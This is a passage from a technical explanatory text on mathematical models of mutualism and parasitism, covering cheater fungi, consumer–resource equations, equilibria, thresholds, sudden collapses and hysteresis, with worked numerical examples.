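Richer soil might also change which fungus lives on the roots. Neuhauser and Fargione added a cheater, a second fungus that takes carbon and gives the plant nothing. The two fungi also compete, and each has a coefficient for how strongly it crowds the other. The supplying fungus keeps the values from the first example, including e = 1. The cheater takes more carbon per unit (0.4 rather than 0.3) and grows more slowly (b = 2 rather than 3), but it is the stronger competitor. With coefficients of 1.65 for the cheater's effect on the supplier and 0.6128 for the reverse,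 they found these stable states:

| Plant's solo density | Plant | Supplying fungus | Cheater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.39 | 6.18 | 0 |
| 2 (second stable state) | 2.21 | 1.15 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 0.89 | 2.86 |
| 20 | 2.67 | 0 | 4.33 |

On the poorest soil, a few cheaters cannot spread among established suppliers, but a large enough group can persist because it first reduces the suppliers that would otherwise crowd it out. At a solo density of 3, the cheater can spread from small numbers, and at 20 it replaces the supplier. Neuhauser and Fargione explain that when plants are sparse, competition between the fungi depends mainly on how fast each grows, which favours the supplier. When plants are dense, it depends more on how strongly each fungus crowds the other, which favours the cheater.

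With the other values fixed, richer soil can change whether a rare cheater can spread only if the supplier's effect on the cheater lies in a narrow range, between about 0.6125 and 0.6167. A rare cheater can always spread below that range and never above it. The result for a rare supplier holds over a wider range. It can spread among established cheaters at a solo density of 2 but not at 20 if the cheater's effect on it is between about 1.62 and 1.80.

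In this example, the plant is no worse off when the cheater outcompetes the supplier. On the richest soil, the plant would reach a density of 20 alone, 2.67 with only the cheater and 2.45 with only the supplier. By the long-term test, both fungi are severe parasites there, and the supplier is slightly worse because it becomes much denser.

The prediction that richer soil favours cheaters also depends on the supplier having a higher ratio of growth rate to death rate than the cheater. This could happen if plants send more carbon to the fungi that supply them best. But if supplying nutrients slows a fungus's growth, the cheater may have the higher ratio. Neuhauser and Fargione conclude that the pattern would then reverse, with cheaters excluding suppliers on poor soil and fertiliser favouring the suppliers.

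They considered it an open question which assumption is more realistic, and noted that only the first matches the shift towards parasitism on fertile soils that researchers had reported. That shift therefore cannot serve as independent evidence for the cheater explanation. The simpler explanation, in which the same fungus becomes less useful as soil improves, needs no assumption about which fungus grows faster.

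### Choosing a test

The choice of test matters most when someone plans to intervene. In the first example, where the plants' solo density is 2, a grower using the long-term test would keep the fungus and might never discover that thinning it could greatly increase plant density. A grower using the marginal test might decide that the fungus was a parasite and eradicate it, which would reduce plant density from 2.39 to 2.

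The marginal test suits decisions about adding or removing some of the partners. At a stable equilibrium, a single small removal has only a temporary effect, because the fungus grows back. But if the grower keeps removing a little, the equilibrium moves along the plant's zero-growth line, and the marginal test correctly predicts whether the plants become denser or sparser.

The same test helps predict how a pair of populations recovers from a small disturbance. In the plant–fungus model, if each population benefits from a small increase in the other at a stable equilibrium, both return to it without oscillating. If the fungus is a parasite by this test, they may oscillate on the way back.

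The long-term test is the relevant one for deciding whether to eradicate a partner permanently. It can be slow to carry out, and its result may depend on the starting densities if the system has several stable states. The net-contribution test is quicker and shows whether the partner is currently a burden on the host. By itself, it cannot show whether a smaller partner population would be better for the host or at what density the host population would eventually settle.

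Published classifications also depend on the test used. In *On detecting interactions between species in population dynamics*, Arthur and Farrow (1987) compared interaction coefficients with the results of growing species separately and together, and found that the two methods often appear to contradict each other. Hale and Valdovinos call stable coexistence mutualistic if it passes either the long-term or the marginal test. Under that rule, the fungus in the first example is a mutualist at a solo density of 2, even though it fails the marginal test.

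All three tests concern populations, whereas experiments often measure individuals. *Definitions of parasitism, considering its potentially opposing effects at different levels* (Rózsa and Garay, 2023) uses invented life histories to show that a partner can affect the two differently. In one example, an uninfected host has one offspring in its second year and five in its third, while an infected host has three in its second year and two in its third. Infection reduces lifetime reproduction from six offspring to five, but it raises the long-run growth of the host's lineage from 1.90-fold to 2.00-fold a year because more of the offspring arrive early. Counting only lifetime offspring would therefore wrongly suggest that the infection slows population growth.

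Holland and DeAngelis use the long-term test in their consumer–resource models. They call coexistence mutualistic when both species settle at higher densities than each would reach alone.

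## The equations for two-way exchange

In Holland and DeAngelis's model of two-way exchange, a partner turns from helpful to harmful when the loss from supplying it exceeds the gain from consuming what it supplies. This change follows from how the two species feed, so the modeller does not have to assume it.

### Gains and losses from feeding

For a population M1 with a partner M2, the general equation is

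per-capita growth rate of M1 = r₁ + c₁ × uptake − q₁ × loss − d₁M1

Uptake is what the average individual of M1 takes from M2, and loss is what it gives up to M2. Without the partner, both are zero and M1 grows logistically to its solo density, r₁/d₁. A plant's uptake may be measured in milligrams of phosphorus and its loss in milligrams of carbon, so the conversion rates c₁ and q₁ turn both into changes in the per-capita growth rate.

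Holland and DeAngelis adapted their formulas from the Rosenzweig–MacArthur model of 1963, a standard model of predation. Uptake follows the saturating curve introduced earlier, with a₁₂ as its ceiling and h₂ as the density of M2 at which it reaches half of that:

uptake = a₁₂M2 / (h₂ + M2)

M1's loss depends on how M2 feeds. One individual of M2 takes β₁M1/(e₁ + M1) from the M1 population, which is also a saturating curve, with β₁ as its ceiling and e₁ as the density of M1 at which intake reaches half of it. All the individuals of M2 together take β₁M1M2/(e₁ + M1). Dividing this total by M1 gives the average individual's share:

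loss = β₁M2 / (e₁ + M1)

*Periodic Oscillations and Transient Dynamics Caused by Saturating Density-Dependent Benefits and Costs* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the cost per individual in the same way for a related model, dividing the total cost to the population by its density.

The complete equations are

dM1/dt = M1 [r₁ + c₁a₁₂M2/(h₂ + M2) − q₁β₁M2/(e₁ + M1) − d₁M1]

dM2/dt = M2 [r₂ + c₂a₂₁M1/(h₁ + M1) − q₂β₂M1/(e₂ + M2) − d₂M2]

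The second equation is the mirror image of the first. Removing the loss term from one of them gives a model of one-way consumption.

Holland and DeAngelis, like Hale and Valdovinos, describe the cost in this model as saturating, a term that is easy to misread. The amount each consumer takes levels off as its supplier becomes more common. But if the number of consumers doubles while the supplier's density stays the same, each supplier loses twice as much.

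### One term levels off and the other keeps rising

In their example of two facultative partners, Holland and DeAngelis use the same values for both species: r = 0.3, a = 0.6, β = 0.2, c = q = 1, d = 0.01 and h = e = 0.3. The densities and growth rates below come from solving the equations with these values, not from the paper.

Each population alone settles at 30. When M1 is at that density, its own growth and its self-limitation cancel out, so any change comes from the partner:

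| M2 | Gain per individual of M1 | Loss per individual of M1 | Growth rate of M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.007 | +0.455 |
| 5 | 0.566 | 0.033 | +0.533 |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.066 | +0.517 |
| 30 | 0.594 | 0.198 | +0.396 |
| 60 | 0.597 | 0.396 | +0.201 |
| 90.6 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0 |
| 120 | 0.599 | 0.792 | −0.194 |

The first five individuals of M2 provide almost all the benefit that M1 can use. Each additional one takes as much from M1 as each of the first five but adds almost no benefit.

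The two ceilings determine when M1's gains and losses balance. When neither population is very sparse, each M1 individual gains close to 0.6, and each M2 individual causes the M1 population as a whole to lose close to 0.2. M1's gains and losses therefore balance when M2 is about three times as dense as M1.

M1's own density matters too, because its individuals share the loss. If M2 is at 30, the loss per individual is 0.198 when M1 is at 30, 1.13 when M1 is at 5 and 4.6 when M1 is at 1. The gain is 0.594 in all three cases. An extra individual of M1 competes with the others but also reduces the loss to each of them. Mian and colleagues note that in this model competition within a species weakens as its partner becomes denser. When M1 is at 10 and M2 is at 30, the reduction in loss outweighs the competition, so M1 would grow faster if there were more of it.

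Some models in this tradition include only the benefits. *Coexistence of coinvading species with mutualism and competition* describes two competitors that share a mutualist. The benefits saturate, as researchers have observed between figs and fig wasps and between ants and the aphids or treehoppers they tend. The growth equations have no term for the cost of supplying a partner. If we set q to zero in the example above, the two populations settle at 89.8 each, and neither can harm the other at any density.

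### Six equilibria and three outcomes

With the loss terms included, M1's zero-growth line is a lobe. It starts at M1's solo density (M1 = 30, M2 = 0) and runs sharply to the right, because even a few partners help M1 a great deal. It reaches its rightmost point at M1 = 86, M2 = 8.5. It then bends back to the left as M2 increases, peaks at M2 = 101.5, and falls steeply towards the origin, meeting the M2 axis at about M2 = 1.2. M1 grows inside the lobe and shrinks outside it. M2's zero-growth line is the reflection of M1's across the diagonal M1 = M2.

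Together with the axes, the two lines produce six equilibria:

| M1 | M2 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Unstable |
| 0 | 30 | Stable |
| 25.6 | 83.2 | Saddle point |
| 69.8 | 69.8 | Stable |
| 83.2 | 25.6 | Saddle point |
| 30 | 0 | Stable |

At the central equilibrium, both species are more than twice as dense as they would be alone. A separatrix runs from the origin through each saddle point, and the two curves divide the plane into three basins of attraction. Populations that start between the curves both settle at a density of 69.8. If M2 starts too dense relative to M1, M1 dies out and M2 settles at 30, and vice versa. Holland and DeAngelis found that the central basin is the largest, so most starting densities lead to coexistence.

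Hale and Valdovinos describe the boundary as a threshold in the ratio of consumers to the population they feed on. In this example, the critical ratio depends on population density. When M2 is at 20, M1 dies out if M2 outnumbers it by more than about 1.9 to 1. The critical ratio is 3.2 at the saddle point and 3.7 when M2 is at 112. It is lower when the populations are sparse because M2 can still multiply quickly, so a small excess of M2 soon becomes a large one.

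These boundaries also determine whether the partnership can begin. Suppose M2 has settled at 30 and a few individuals of M1 arrive. Each gains 0.594 from M2 but loses up to 20, because 30 consumers are feeding on only a few individuals. The newcomers disappear at once. M1 must arrive at a density of about 14 to establish itself. In the Lotka–Volterra example at the start, by contrast, any number of newcomers could multiply.

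This barrier depends heavily on e, the supplier density at which a consumer feeds at half its maximum rate. With e = 0.3, M2 can feed at nearly its maximum rate even when M1 is scarce. If e₁ were above about 6.7, M2 would take so little from a sparse M1 population that a few newcomers could multiply.

### How the more numerous partner ends up with less

Suppose M1 starts at a density of 10 and M2 at 30. At first both populations grow, M1 at a rate of 0.21 and M2 at 0.52. As M2 grows, each individual of M1 loses more, while M1's gain is already close to its ceiling. M1 stops growing shortly before time 1, at a density of about 11.

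M2 keeps growing because even a shrinking M1 population supplies it well. As M1 declines, each remaining individual has to supply more consumers, so the decline accelerates. By around time 3, M1 has practically disappeared. M2 peaks at a little over 70, then loses M1's benefit and falls back to 30.

If M1 had started at 15 instead of 10, both populations would have settled at 69.8, more than double the density at which M2 did settle. Holland and DeAngelis likewise conclude that, in general, overexploitation may increase the exploiter's density for a while, but both species are denser in the long run without it.

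Removing some of M2 at the beginning would also have prevented the collapse. With M1 at 10, the boundary lies at an M2 density of about 19, so cutting M2 from 30 to 15 would save M1, and M2 would end at 69.8 rather than 30. This fits Hale and Valdovinos's advice that managers facing overexploitation should make the two densities more equal. M1's population shows no sign of trouble while it is still growing, but the cut has to come early, because soon after M1 starts to shrink, saving it takes a much larger cut in M2.

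### When one or both partners are obligate

Holland and DeAngelis represent an obligate partner by setting its r to zero. In their two-way examples, they also raise its uptake ceiling from 0.6 to 0.9, so it gains more from the other species. Together, these changes hardly affect the stable state with both species present. If both are obligate, for instance, they settle at 69.7 each.

The outcomes of overexploitation change more, because an obligate species has no solo density to fall back to:

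| Partners | Equilibria | If M2 overexploits M1 | If M1 overexploits M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facultative | 6 | M1 dies out, M2 persists | M2 dies out, M1 persists |
| M1 facultative, M2 obligate | 5 | Both die out | M2 dies out, M1 persists |
| Both obligate | 4 | Both die out | Both die out |

An obligate consumer that destroys its supplier thus destroys itself as well. Holland and DeAngelis predict that overexploitation by obligate consumers should be uncommon.

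Setting r to zero makes a population mildly dependent on its partner. Alone, it shrinks only because of its own crowding, so its decline slows as its density falls. With d = 0.01, it takes 10 units of time to halve from a density of 10, but 100 units to halve from a density of 1. Two obligate partners can still grow when both are very sparse, because each helps the other more than it harms it. The origin is therefore an unstable equilibrium even when both species need each other.

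This creates a difficulty for the outcomes in which both species die out. In the equations, M1 falls to a tiny density but never reaches zero. M2 then declines, and once it has dropped to about 1, M1 can begin to grow again. Both species therefore die out only if M1's tiny remaining density is treated as zero, which is reasonable for any real population because a tiny fraction of an individual cannot reproduce.

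Song and colleagues define an obligate partner more strictly, as one whose death rate exceeds its birth rate whenever it is alone. Extinction is then a stable state, and a very sparse pair cannot recover. Giving both obligate partners a negative r has the same effect in Holland and DeAngelis's equations. With r = −0.1 and the other values unchanged, two equally dense populations die out if they start below about 0.05 each and otherwise settle at 59.6. These partners are at risk when both are too sparse to support each other, and also when one is too dense for the other to support.

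### Three thresholds for the same population

The three tests from the previous section give very different answers about M2's effect on M1. For the marginal test, the equations give

effect of one more M2 = 0.18/(0.3 + M2)² − 0.2/(0.3 + M1)

The first part is the extra gain, which shrinks rapidly as M2 increases. The second is the extra loss, which does not depend on M2 at all. They are equal when

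(0.3 + M2)² = 0.9(0.3 + M1)

With M1 at 30, this gives M2 = 4.9. Any additional partners beyond that density slow M1's growth.

For the net-contribution test, the threshold is where gain and loss are equal:

0.6M2/(0.3 + M2) = 0.2M2/(0.3 + M1), so M2 = 3M1 + 0.6

With M1 at 30, the partners as a group become harmful when M2 exceeds 90.6.

The long-term result depends on which side of the separatrix the populations start. The separatrix has no simple formula, but tracing it numerically from the saddle point shows that it passes through M2 = 112 when M1 = 30. With M1 starting at 30, M1 dies out if M2 starts above 112. If M2 starts below 112, both species eventually settle at 69.8, unless M2 starts below a second, much lower threshold, in which case M1 wipes it out.

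As M2 increases, it therefore crosses three thresholds, at 4.9, 90.6 and about 112. Between the first two, adding more M2 harms M1, but the overall effect of M2 on M1 is still positive. Between the second and third, M2 harms M1 overall at first, but the populations recover and end up as mutualists.

At the stable equilibrium of 69.8 each, M1 gains 0.597 from M2 and loses 0.199, for a net contribution of +0.398. One more unit of M2 would lower M1's growth rate by 0.0028. The same figures apply to M1's effect on M2, so each species benefits the other overall, but a small increase in either would slow the other's growth.

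This equilibrium looks like competition if we apply only the marginal test, with each species limiting the other. Both species pass the test at the same time only when both densities are below 0.6, a very small region of the phase plane that two growing populations soon leave.

### What a single measurement can miss

Suppose an ecologist finds the two species at 69.8 each and removes a tenth of M2. M1 begins to grow at a rate of about 0.02. Another ecologist removes all of M2 from a different plot, and M1 begins to shrink at a rate of 0.40. The first might report that M2 harms M1, and the second that M1 needs M2. Both experiments are sound, but each supports a conclusion only about the size of removal it tested.

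A manager who relied on the first result could do serious damage. If M2 is suddenly cut from 69.8 to 20, M1 initially grows at a rate of 0.14, which seems to confirm that M2 was limiting its growth. But M2 is now below the boundary, which is at about 23 when M1 is at 69.8. M1 overexploits the remaining M2 and eventually falls to 30, less than half its original density.

Continuous control avoids this by holding M2 at a chosen density, restocking it if necessary. If M1 starts at 69.8, it settles as follows:

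| M2 held at | M1 settles at |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 75.9 |
| 8.5 | 86.0 |
| 35 | 80.9 |
| 69.8 | 69.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 |
| 102 | 0 |

M1 does best when M2's density is 8.5, about an eighth of its natural level. M2 would die out at that density without continued restocking, because the much denser M1 population would overexploit it.

An ecologist who tested the partnership only by removing M2 entirely would miss a different danger, that a small increase in M2 can drive M1 extinct. With M2 held at 100, M1 is still well above its solo density, so the partnership passes the long-term test. But M1's zero-growth line peaks at an M2 density of 101.5, and above that M1's only equilibrium is extinction. M1 then falls from about 45 to zero without passing through a stable state in which it is worse off than alone. Hale and Valdovinos similarly note that an exploiter and its victim can coexist in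 Zhang's model, whereas parasitism in Holland and DeAngelis's model mostly ends in extinction.

Tests of M1's current growth are no better at predicting what will happen to the pair:

| Start (M1, M2) | Effect of one more M2 on M1 | Net contribution of M2 to M1 | M1's growth rate | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 4 | +0.003 | +0.53 | +0.53 | M2 dies out, M1 ends at 30 |
| 10, 30 | −0.019 | +0.01 | +0.21 | M1 dies out, M2 ends at 30 |
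| 30, 100 | −0.007 | −0.06 | −0.06 | Both settle at 69.8 |
| 69.8, 69.8 | −0.003 | +0.40 | 0 | No change |

In the first row, M1 is thriving and M2 passes both tests, but M2 is shrinking at a rate of 0.54. Someone who monitored only M1 would see a successful mutualism until M2 was gone. In the second row, M1 is growing and still gains slightly from M2 overall, but M1 is about to die out. In the third row, M2 fails both tests and M1 is shrinking. M1 falls only to about 29 before it recovers, because M2 is so crowded that it declines faster.

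The final state depends on the densities of both populations and on how quickly each is changing. To predict it, an ecologist would need to measure both populations and estimate the gain and loss terms for each.

### When the cost per partner rises

So far only the densities have changed. The parameters can change too, for example if each partner begins to take more from the other. In the example, suppose that β rises for both species while everything else stays the same:

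| β | Stable density with both present | Saddle point (and its mirror image) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 69.8 each | 25.6, 83.2 |
| 0.25 | 64.8 each | 35.9, 78.0 |
| 0.31 | None | None off the diagonal |

A higher cost lowers the density of both species slightly, but it moves the saddle points much further. When the densities are far above 0.3, one can ignore h and e. The ratio R of the denser population to the sparser one at a saddle point is then given by

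R + 1/R = 0.9/β − 1

This makes R about 3.2 when β is 0.2 and 2.1 when β is 0.25. When β reaches 0.3, R is 1, so the saddle points meet the stable equilibrium between them. In the full equations, this happens when β is just above 0.30. Beyond that point, two exactly equal populations could still balance, but any difference between them would grow until one species died out and the other fell to 30.

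The tests of benefit give little warning. At β = 0.30, both species have a density of 59.9, almost twice their solo density, and each still adds about 0.30 to the other's growth rate. Slower recovery from disturbances is a clearer warning. If one population is slightly denser than the other, the difference halves in about 2 time units at β = 0.20, about 4.5 at β = 0.25, and more than 100 at β = 0.30.

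The system also shows hysteresis. If β returns to 0.20 after M1 has died out, the equilibrium at 69.8 exists again. But with M2 at 30, M1 would need a density of about 14 to re-establish itself, unless someone first reduced M2.

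## One-way consumption and the collapse of the supplier

Either partner can overexploit the other in two-way exchange, but only the consumer can in one-way consumption, because only the supplier gives up something its partner can deplete. For example, a bird that eats a plant's fruit helps the plant by carrying its seeds away. According to the textbook chapter *Mutualisms*, the seeds may escape enemies that build up near the parent plant, and some may land in better habitat.

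In the one-way version of Holland and DeAngelis's model, M1 is the supplier and M2 the consumer, and the equation for M2 has no loss term:

dM1/dt = M1 [r₁ + c₁a₁₂M2/(h₂ + M2) − q₁β₁M2/(e₁ + M1) − d₁M1]

dM2/dt = M2 [r₂ + c₂a₂₁M1/(h₁ + M1) − d₂M2]

The equation for M1 is the same as before, except that its second term now represents a service, such as seed dispersal, instead of a resource. M2 can only gain from M1, so wherever the two coexist at equilibrium, M2 is above the density it would reach alone, while M1 may be above or below the density it would reach alone.

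### Five equilibria and two basins

For two facultative partners, Holland and DeAngelis use the same values as for two-way exchange. Unless the text says otherwise, the densities in this section come from solving the equations, not from the papers.

M1's zero-growth line is the same lobe as before, but M2's no longer bends back. It starts at M2's solo density of 30, climbs to 76 by the time M1 reaches a density of 1, and then levels off just below 90. The equilibria are:

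| M1 | M2 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Unstable |
| 0 | 30 | Stable |
| 29.2 | 89.4 | Saddle point |
| 60.1 | 89.7 | Stable |
| 30 | 0 | Saddle point |

The last of these was stable in two-way exchange because an established M1 population could wipe out a few M2 newcomers. With one-way consumption, the newcomers gain 0.594 each and lose nothing, so they always multiply. The one remaining separatrix divides the plane into a basin where both species persist and a basin where M1 dies out.

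Holland and DeAngelis conclude that one-way consumption leads to coexistence from a wider range of starting densities than two-way exchange does. In this example, however, M1 is slightly easier to overexploit. If M1 starts at 30, it dies out when M2 starts above about 94, compared with 112 with two-way exchange, because M2 has no losses to slow its growth.

M1's final density also falls from 69.8 to 60.1, while M2's rises from 69.8 to 89.7. M1's own equation has not changed, so it does worse only because M2 is denser. The supplier is therefore better off when its partner also bears a cost.

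As in two-way exchange, a facultative M2 that overexploits M1 falls back to its solo density, whereas an obligate one dies out too.

### A consumer with growing support from elsewhere

Suppose the birds find more and more food unrelated to the plant. This raises r₂, the rate at which M2 can grow without M1, and changes nothing else. If r₂ is negative, M2 declines without M1 even when M2 is sparse.

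| r₂ | M2 alone | M1 with partner | M2 with partner | M1 at the saddle point between coexistence and collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 85.9 | 9.8 | None |
| 0 | 0 | 73.5 | 59.8 | 15.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 19.3 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 65.6 | 79.7 | 23.7 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 60.1 | 89.7 | 29.2 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 50.9 | 99.6 | 38.5 |
| 0.42 | 42 | 0 | 42 | None |

M1 does best when M2 depends on it heavily. At r₂ = −0.5 there is no threshold, although a large temporary excess of M2 could still leave very few individuals of M1. As M2 becomes more independent, M1's density falls and the threshold rises toward it. The stable equilibrium and the saddle point merge in a fold at r₂ of about 0.419, with M1 at 44.7 and M2 at 101.5, and at higher r₂ M1 goes extinct.

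The collapse is easiest to understand by comparing what M1 can replace with what M2 takes. When M2 is dense, its service adds almost 0.6 to M1's per-capita growth rate, and a few more or fewer consumers make no real difference to that. Before any losses to M2, the M1 population therefore grows by about

M1 × (0.9 − 0.01 M1)

per unit of time. This surplus is 18 when M1 is at 60, peaks at about 20.3 when M1 is at 45, and is 18 again when M1 is at 30. Each individual of M2 takes close to 0.2, so at a density of 90 the consumers take about 18 in total. M1 can balance that at a density of about 60 or about 30, and these are the stable equilibrium and the saddle point.

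When M1's density is above 45, a small drop in M1 increases the surplus, and M1 recovers. Below 45, a drop reduces the surplus, but the consumers keep taking the same amount. Once M2 is dense enough to take more than 20.3, M1 cannot replace what it loses at any density.

M2 declines too late for M1 to recover. Each individual of M2 gains almost as much when M1 is at 5 (0.566) as when M1 is at 60 (0.597). Only when M1 has almost gone does M2 decline, from about 102 to 42. In many predator–prey systems, by contrast, predators decline as their prey become scarce, which gives the prey a chance to recover.

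### What an observer would see before the collapse

Just before the fold, M1 is almost 50 percent denser than it would be alone, so M2 passes the long-term test right up to the collapse. It also passes the net-contribution test, since it still adds 0.147 to M1's per-capita growth rate after costs. M2 fails the marginal test at every value of r₂ in the table where the two coexist, because M1 would grow faster with slightly fewer consumers. Failing this test at r₂ = 0.4 is therefore no more of a warning than failing it at 0.

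The drop in M1 with each increase in r₂ is more informative. Raising r₂ from 0 to 0.1 lowers M1 by 3.6, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers M1 by 9.2. M1 also recovers more slowly from small disturbances as r₂ rises, taking about 1.2 units of time to halve the deviation at r₂ = 0, 2.3 at r₂ = 0.3 and 5.6 at r₂ = 0.4.

Larger disturbances become more dangerous long before the fold. M1 could suddenly lose three quarters of its population and still recover at r₂ = 0, but only just over half at 0.3 and just under a quarter at 0.4. A drought or a disease could therefore trigger the collapse while the stable equilibrium still exists.

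If r₂ rises only slightly past the fold, M1 declines slowly at first. For example, if r₂ rises from 0.41 to 0.43 and stays there, M1 takes more than 30 time units to fall from 49 to 40, about 10 more to reach 30, and fewer than 5 more to disappear. During the slow phase, M1 is still well above its solo density, and an observer could easily mistake the decline for a move to a slightly lower equilibrium.

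This is also when intervention works. If someone reduces r₂ to 0.3 while M1 is above about 31, M1 returns to 60.1. Below that density, the same reduction no longer lets M1 recover.

### Why reversing the change does not bring M1 back

With M1 gone, M2 settles at its solo density, which is 42 if r₂ is 0.42. A few M1 newcomers would have to feed all those consumers, and each would lose about 28 per unit of time while gaining only 0.6. Reducing r₂ to 0.3 lowers the loss to 20, which is still too high for M1 to return. The system therefore shows hysteresis, because the two species coexisted at r₂ = 0.3 before the collapse.

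The per-capita growth rate of a few newcomers of M1 is

0.3 + 0.6M2/(0.3 + M2) − 0.667M2

and it is positive only if M2 is below about 1.2. For M2 to settle that low on its own, r₂ would have to fall below 0.012, although the collapse occurred at 0.419.

Even then M1 may not recover fully. At r₂ = 0.01, the newcomers multiply at first, but M2 feeds on them and multiplies as well. M1 stalls at a density of about 0.001, at which a real population would probably go extinct.

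There are two better ways to restore the pair. One is to reintroduce many individuals of M1 at once. At r₂ = 0.3, with M2 at 30, M1 needs a starting density of about 16. The other is to remove M2, let a few individuals of M1 grow to 30, and then reintroduce a few individuals of M2. The pair then reaches 60.1 and 89.7. With the same parameters, whether M1 survives can depend on which species becomes established first.

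### When each consumer takes more

Raising β₁, the most that one consumer can take, has the same effect as raising r₂. With r₂ fixed at 0.3, raising β₁ from 0.20 to 0.22 lowers M1 from 60.1 to 52.3. The stable state vanishes in a fold at a β₁ of about 0.227, where M1 is again near 44.7 and the consumers' total take, β₁ × M2, is again about 20.3. This time, though, the number of consumers, M2, stays between 89.6 and 89.7 until the collapse, so a census of consumers would not reveal the problem.

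A 13 percent increase in β₁ is enough to destroy M1. β₁ would then have to fall to about 0.008, a twenty-fifth of its original value, for a few newcomers to return and grow to a high density while M2 is at 30.

Holland and DeAngelis consider it unlikely that an increase in fruit-eating animals would ever drive a plant population extinct in nature, although their equations predict it. They recommend fitting the form of each term to the species concerned. The collapse depends on consumers that take almost as much when their supplier is rare as when it is common. In the example, they still feed at half their maximum rate when M1 is at 0.3, or 1 percent of its solo density. Most fruit-eating birds would presumably have turned to other food before the plants became that rare.

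### Outcomes across the range of parameters

Holland and DeAngelis found six combinations of effects in 2009: mutualism, parasitism, competition, commensalism (one species gains and the other is unaffected), amensalism (one loses and the other is unaffected) and neutralism (neither is affected). The one-way equations above can produce only mutualism, parasitism and commensalism during coexistence, because M2 always gains. The other three require the consumer to lose something as well.

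Wang and DeAngelis (2011), in *Transitions of interaction outcomes in a uni-directional consumer-resource system*, divided the parameter space of a one-way model into four regions: mutualism, commensalism, parasitism and amensalism. Amensalism can arise when M2 drives M1 extinct and returns to the density it would have alone, because M2 then gains nothing from M1's loss. The outcome moves smoothly between regions as the parameters change continuously. Wang and DeAngelis also proved that the populations cannot cycle in this model, but they describe situations in which the outcome itself oscillates, presumably because conditions such as the seasons move the parameters back and forth across a boundary.

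Wang, DeAngelis and Holland (2011), in *Uni-directional consumer-resource theory characterizing transitions of interaction outcomes*, studied a different kind of one-way consumption, in which the consumer only harms its resource but the resource both helps and harms the consumer. An example is a predator whose prey can kill its eggs or young. Mutualism is impossible here because the consumer never benefits the resource. The six regions they found correspond to predation or parasitism, amensalism and competition. If the prey harm the predator more than they benefit it as food, both species lose and the outcome is competition.

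Wang and colleagues used this model to explain the plankton experiments in Urabe and Sterner's (1996) *Regulation of herbivore growth by the balance of light and nutrients*. Herbivore production was highest at an intermediate ratio of light to nutrients. When light was scarce relative to nutrients, more light produced more algae, and the herbivores that ate them grew faster. Once light was plentiful relative to nutrients, adding more made the algae poorer food, and the herbivores grew more slowly.

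In both the model and the experiments, a resource can help its consumer under some conditions and hold it back under others. But algae that are poor food differ from prey that attack. Urabe and Sterner attribute the decline in herbivore growth to the algae's chemical composition, which a model that tracks just the densities of two species can represent only indirectly. The experiments therefore support the general pattern more than the specific mechanism of prey attacking their consumers.

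### Why some transitions are smooth and others sudden

M1 can move gradually from mutualism to parasitism and still collapse suddenly. The boundary between mutualism and parasitism is where M1's density with its partner equals its density alone, and the population can cross it without any abrupt change. The sudden collapse occurs when the equilibrium M1 has been following disappears.

Whether the supplier disappears depends largely on how much consumers take when it is rare. Liu, Magal and Ruan (2015), in *Oscillations in Age-Structured Models of Consumer-Resource Mutualisms*, extended Wang and DeAngelis's model by adding the time consumers need to mature. In their equations, each supplier loses β₁ × M2, where M2 is the consumer density, however many other suppliers there are. The amount each consumer takes is therefore proportional to the supplier density, M1.

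If M1's loss in the main example is replaced with 0.0033 × M2 and everything else stays the same, M1 still settles at 60.1 when r₂ = 0.3, so the two models could not be distinguished from a single survey of the two populations. At r₂ = 0.42, M1 now settles at about 56 instead of going extinct. It falls below its solo density of 30 only when r₂ reaches about 1.2, and it approaches zero near r₂ = 2.7. As r₂ rises, M2 changes from a mutualist into a parasite with no jump and no hysteresis.

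Real consumers probably lie between these extremes. In Holland and DeAngelis's equations, e₁ is the supplier density at which consumers feed at half their maximum rate. Suppose that M2 is dense enough to provide nearly its full service and that its density does not depend on M1. If M2 then increases gradually, the fold occurs when M1 is at about

(90 − e₁) / 2

The 90 is the density that M1 would reach if M2 helped it without taking anything. This gives three possibilities:

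| e₁ | What happens to M1 as M2 increases |
|---|---|
| Below 30 | It collapses from above its solo density |
| Between 30 and 90 | It declines gradually to below its solo density and then collapses |
| Above 90 | It declines gradually to zero |

In the middle case there is a period of parasitism before the collapse, so the long-term test does give a warning.

When e₁ is small, M1 collapses from a density of about (r₁ + a₁₂)/(2d₁). This is above its solo density, r₁/d₁, only if a₁₂, the most that M2 can add to M1's growth, is larger than r₁. The long-term test is therefore least useful for the most helpful partners, because their help keeps M1 above its solo density until it collapses.

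*Mutualisms* includes an example with a smaller benefit, based on the 2009 paper. Both species have r = 1 and d = 0.01, so each has a solo density of 100. The example also sets a₁₂ = 0.4, β₁ = 0.3 and h = e = 0.3. Holland and DeAngelis changed the interaction from mutualism to predation by raising a₂₁, the most that M2 can gain from M1, from 0.25 to 0.4. Solving the equations shows that M1 falls from 104 to about 97, passing its solo density when a₂₁ is about 0.34. The transition is smooth over this range, but if a₂₁ continues to rise, the model reaches a fold at 0.64, where M1 collapses from about 70.

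Jumps can also occur when the consumer takes nothing that the supplier needs. Wang, Wu and DeAngelis (2018), in *Global dynamics of a mutualism–competition model with one resource and multiple consumers*, analysed a plant and a pollinator that cannot live without it. In simplified notation, their per-capita growth rates are

plant: R − dM1 − b/(1 + M2)

pollinator: −u + aM1/(1 + M2)

R is the growth rate of a sparse plant population with unlimited pollinators, and b is how much that rate falls when there are no pollinators. The pollinator dies at rate u and gains more from each plant when the reward, a, is higher. Wang and colleagues' conditions imply that, as the reward declines, the pollinator can disappear suddenly if b is more than half of R, meaning that pollinators can more than double the plant's growth rate. Otherwise, the pollinator dwindles gradually.

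For instance, with R = 1, d = 0.01, u = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the plant has a solo density of 20. When the reward falls to 0.0032, the pollinator's density collapses from 0.6 to zero, and the plant's drops from 50 to 20. A few pollinators can re-establish the population only if the reward rises above 0.005. If b is 0.4, the pollinator's density instead declines gradually, reaching zero at a reward of about 0.0017, and the plant gradually approaches its solo density of 60.

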